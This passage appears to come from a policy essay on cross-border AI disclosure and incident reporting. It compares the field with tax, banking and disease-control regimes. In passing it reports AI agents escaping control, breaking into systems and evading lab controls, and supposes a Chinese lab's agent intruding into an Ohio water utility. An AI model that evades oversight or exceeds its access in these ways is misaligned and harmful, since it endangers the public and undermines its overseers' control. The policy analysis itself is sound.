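Mark MacCarthy makes a stronger claim for agreement in Brookings' *Transparency is the best first step towards better digital governance* (2022). He had drafted a report from discussions among officials who work on platform regulation in several countries. One of its conclusions was that international cooperation would be "essential" to workable disclosure rules. He argued that platforms operate worldwide and that nobody gains when regulators pursue conflicting aims. He wanted governments to agree urgently on one standard way for companies to report on content moderation. He has also urged platform regulators to cooperate through the G7 and G20.

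The incident rules show why shared definitions matter. OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face break-in, but officials in California, the company's home state, said it did not meet their threshold. If each authority published a yearly count, the same event could be counted in Europe but not in California, and a reader comparing the totals might conclude that AI was safer in California.

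A standard form could also save money. X complained that answering Ofcom's questions about moderation would cost millions of pounds, and a second regulator that defined the categories differently could make X redo much of the work. The saving would be smaller for AI incident reports, since California and New York each require only four basic items.

These are good reasons to cooperate, but "essential" goes too far if it means that a government must wait for others. California required safety frameworks before New York or Illinois did. The EU obtained a compliance plan from X, and Ofcom won its case against three platforms, without a worldwide reporting form. According to MacCarthy's own report, a more immediate condition for success is that each jurisdiction has a regulator able to interpret and enforce its rules, and a country can set up such a regulator by itself.

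A government acting alone can also reduce the burden of overlapping rules. Trachtman distinguishes harmonisation, in which states adopt the same rule, from recognition, in which one state accepts compliance with another's rule as satisfying its own. Recognition doesn't have to be mutual. Australia could accept a copy of whatever a company had filed with the European Commission, provided that it arrived on time and covered the harm in Australia.

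Settling on a standard early carries a risk. If the G7 had adopted California's definition of an incident in 2025, every member might have missed the break-ins that hurt nobody. The EU's Code of Practice used a broader list, so the events of 2026 revealed what California's definition leaves out. Governments will probably write a better common definition after seeing several tried.

### Tax, banks and disease

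Trachtman looks to taxation, financial regulation and the control of infectious disease for ideas about cooperation on platforms. Each field has rules for sharing information between states, and AI disclosure partly resembles each of them.

*Taxation.* A multinational group can shift its profits on paper to a low-tax country, so a tax office needs to know what the group earns elsewhere. Under an OECD scheme, a group with annual revenue of at least €750 million files one report, normally with its home tax authority, that lists its earnings and taxes in each country. That authority shares the report in confidence with the other participating countries where the group operates. If it doesn't, those countries can in some circumstances demand the report from the group's local companies.

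This would suit the confidential summaries that California collects about models used only inside a company. The developer would file once, and California or the federal government would pass the summary to partner countries. The fallback is also useful because it lets a state keep its own duty in reserve in case the agreement fails. But tax reports can arrive a year after the period they cover, which is too late for a hospital running altered software.

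Banking offers a closer model for checking what companies claim. The supervisor in a bank's home country oversees the whole group, while supervisors elsewhere watch its local business and share what they find. Examiners from the home country can visit a foreign branch if the host country allows it. With AI, regulators from host countries would usually be the ones visiting, since Australia or France would want to see what happens at a laboratory in San Francisco. Bank supervisors have also spent decades agreeing on how to measure a bank's capital, while AI regulators have no comparable measure of how safe a model is.

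Urgent incident reporting is most like disease control. Under the International Health Regulations, a country has 24 hours after assessing an outbreak to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the event may be an international emergency. The WHO can also use unofficial reports and ask the government to verify them. In both fields, an early warning helps even before anyone knows how serious the event is, because others can look for the same problem. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked and found three intrusions by its own models.

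The two fields also share a weakness, which is that reporting can hurt whoever does it. A country that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourism, which gives it a reason to delay, and a company that reports an escaped agent risks lawsuits and bad publicity. The American and Chinese governments could have even more to lose, since an honest account of how an agent broke in might reveal to a rival what the model can do. Triolo thinks that whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

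The comparison is weaker on detection, because many doctors can notice an outbreak, but a model that evades its controls inside a laboratory may leave traces that only its developer can read. A rule modelled on the health regulations would therefore need a domestic duty on companies to tell their government about such events. It would also need a body to receive the reports. Disease reports go to the WHO, which almost every country belongs to, while the American and Chinese governments plan to report only to each other. China's foreign ministry has said that it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)), but no UN body has the WHO's role for AI incidents.

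### What one state cannot do by itself

Sharing confidential incident reports between governments partly depends on cooperation. California could amend its law to let officials send reports to Australia without Australia's permission. But Australia can't make California send them, and California would want a promise that they would stay secret. The AI Act already makes such a promise a condition for sharing the EU's confidential information with other countries. A standing agreement would let officials send a warning the same day instead of negotiating over confidentiality during an attack.

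Checking a company's claims on site is harder. Under the *Lotus* principle, a state may not send inspectors with official powers into another country without that country's consent. The EU can demand an American developer's documents, but it can't search the developer's San Francisco offices to check the logs against the report. The company could invite inspectors in, unless export controls stopped it from showing them the model. Foreign inspectors would similarly need Beijing's permission to inspect a Chinese developer.

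A government may also need to learn about incidents at developers it cannot reach. If an AI agent from a Hangzhou laboratory broke into a water company in Ohio, the laboratory might have no American office, customers or money for a court to act against. The water company could detect the intrusion but might not be able to tell whether it was an accident or an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article in which the researcher Christopher LaRoche worried about how either government would convince the other that an intrusion was not deliberate. Washington would have to ask Beijing, which could give a useful answer only if the laboratory had told it the truth.
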